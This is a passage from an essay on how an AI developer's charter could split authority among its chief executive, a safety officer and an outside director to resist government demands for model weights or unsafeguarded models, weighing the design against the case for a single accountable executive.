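A supervisor who can only stop things also can't be forced to give an agency the weights, although officials could still pressure the supervisor to take a good model off the market. The stop list covers large training runs, the release of highly capable models, and agents operating outside their test environments, but it wouldn't obviously cover a contract that lets an agency use an existing model for surveillance. And if one body supervised every laboratory, the shared-pressure problem would be larger, because a government that controlled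 that body could affect all the laboratories at once.

The paper is a preprint that argues largely by analogy, and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on don't establish that their measures would work. In one discouraging example, Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They conclude that a power to stop something is unproven until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. A developer could easily run that test by sending its executives a fake Monday letter once a year.

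### A design for the Monday letter

A developer could combine the better parts of these arrangements. Its charter would require three people to consent before the company crosses certain limits: the chief executive, the safety officer and an outside director who owns no stock. All three would have security clearances. An independent body, such as a trust, would have to be told about every exception, and only that body could remove the safety officer or the outside director.

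The limits are public and might cover giving any government the model weights, removing safeguards for one customer, and allowing uses the company has promised to prohibit. Employees therefore know which instructions to question, and officials know in advance that the chief executive can't make these concessions alone. Schelling recommended this kind of constraint.

| Demand | Who must agree to comply? | What happens if the deadline comes first? |
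|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for a customer's data | The legal department | Hand over only what the law requires |
| Pausing a model for 72 hours for a stated safety reason | Any one of the three | Pause it |
| Keeping the model off the market for longer | Two of the three | Restore it |
| Crossing a published limit | All three | Refuse |
| Binding order to cross a limit | Nobody can veto compliance | Obey, unless a court has suspended the order |

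The interim rule covers demands due within hours. It treats demands to switch something off differently from demands to hand something over, because a company can restore a paused model but can't retrieve weights it has handed over. If any one of the three can order a pause, the company refuses a legitimate demand for one 0.1 percent of the time. In June, such a rule would have let a safety officer at Anthropic withdraw the two models without finding the chief executive.

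The drawback is that the company would agree to 87.5 percent of illegitimate pauses. That is tolerable if a pause means three days of lost sales. It is much worse if hospitals depend on the model, or if an official wants it offline during the last three days of an election campaign. The company could keep some critical customers connected and require a second consent if the same agency asks again within a month.

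In the Monday letter, officials ask for a model without safeguards by Friday. The chief executive is willing to comply, but the safety officer isn't. Under this design, her refusal is enough to block the request. If officials revoke her clearance, her power to consent or refuse passes to a deputy whom the independent body has already approved. The company refuses the request until that deputy can read the letter.

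If all three consent, the independent body gets notice the same day and nothing leaves the company for 48 hours. The body can't overrule them, but it can remove the outside director or the safety officer, and a replacement could withdraw consent, though 48 hours may be too short for that. The notice would still make it harder for the three to hide a corrupt bargain, as long as the company declines voluntary demands that forbid such notice.

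A rule that allows removal only for cause must define cause. If an investigation or a criminal charge is enough, officials can produce one, but requiring a conviction could let a corrupt safety officer keep her veto for years. A reasonable compromise is to suspend someone who faces serious evidence of misconduct, let the approved deputy act in the meantime, and require the independent body to state its reasons before it makes the removal permanent. Disagreeing with the chief executive about a demand would never count as cause.

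The design has several weak points. Executives could argue that a new contract doesn't cross a limit, so the safety officer needs the authority to settle unclear cases. Stockholders with enough votes could repeal the arrangement, though changing a charter takes longer than a week and is hard to hide. Officials who can't sway the three people may punish the company instead, as the Pentagon did in February.

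### What joint consent can do about a binding order

The three people can't lawfully stop the company from obeying a valid order, but they can control whether it contests the order. The charter could require a challenge to any order that crosses a published limit unless all three agree to drop the challenge. A chief executive who secretly welcomed the order then couldn't just tell the lawyers not to contest it.

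The company would usually have to comply while its challenge is pending, as Yahoo did in 2008, so this protects customers less than a veto would. But it guarantees that someone contests the demand, which may be all a company can properly do once the state has used a lawful power.

### The case for a single accountable executive

There is a good argument for giving all this authority to one person. A chief executive usually knows more about the company than any outside director, can answer within the hour, and can't blame a committee afterwards. He may also bargain better, because officials know he can deliver what he offers. Most government demands are probably legitimate, and a company that wrongly blocks 27 percent of them could leave a dangerous flaw untested or delay help in an emergency.

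Sharing authority can also make each person less careful. Sah and Stiglitz observe that the more important a decision is, the more people must approve it, and the less any one of them matters. They use this to explain why even senior people feel powerless, but it also gives everyone an excuse. If the safety officer and the outside director each assume the other will catch a bad demand, both may be more likely to agree. In the illustration, if sharing responsibility raises each person's chance of giving in from 0.5 to 0.8, all three consent 51.2 percent of the time, so the company is slightly more likely to give in with two added vetoes than with one executive deciding alone.

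Economic theory also gives some support for leaving this power with the executive. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1984) compares organizations in which any unit can accept a project with those in which every level must approve it. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favor the first kind were more plausible. A majority committee can also be cheaper to bribe than a single person, so replacing the chief executive's decision with a board vote could make capture easier.

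These are strong reasons to let the chief executive handle most demands, and to prefer a few named people over a large committee. They are weaker when the demand is for the model's weights. Economists comparing ways to choose projects can reasonably treat a missed opportunity as about as bad as a failed investment, but a company can reconsider a refusal next week and can't undo a handover. An executive's accountability also comes too late if nobody learns about the demand until the agency has the model. Under the design, the chief executive must still sign, so one person remains responsible for agreeing, but two others can refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want each decision to have a named owner and someone else who can stop it.

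The executive's defenders also argue that dividing authority at one company achieves little while its competitors remain willing to comply. In a footnote, Sah and Stiglitz describe an economy of many firms as roughly "a polyarchy of hierarchies." A government that wants a model for domestic surveillance needs only one of three developers to agree. If a single executive decides at each, the chance that at least one complies is 87.5 percent in the illustration. That chance falls to 78 percent if only one company adopts joint consent, and to 33 percent if all three do.

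Vetoes also obstruct legitimate demands less across the industry than at any single company. Each company would wrongly block 27.1 percent of legitimate demands, but all three would block the same one only about 2 percent of the time, so an agency with a legitimate demand could usually find a supplier. This doesn't help when the agency needs to test one particular company's model. The figures also depend on the companies deciding independently, but after February every developer knew what had happened to the one that refused.
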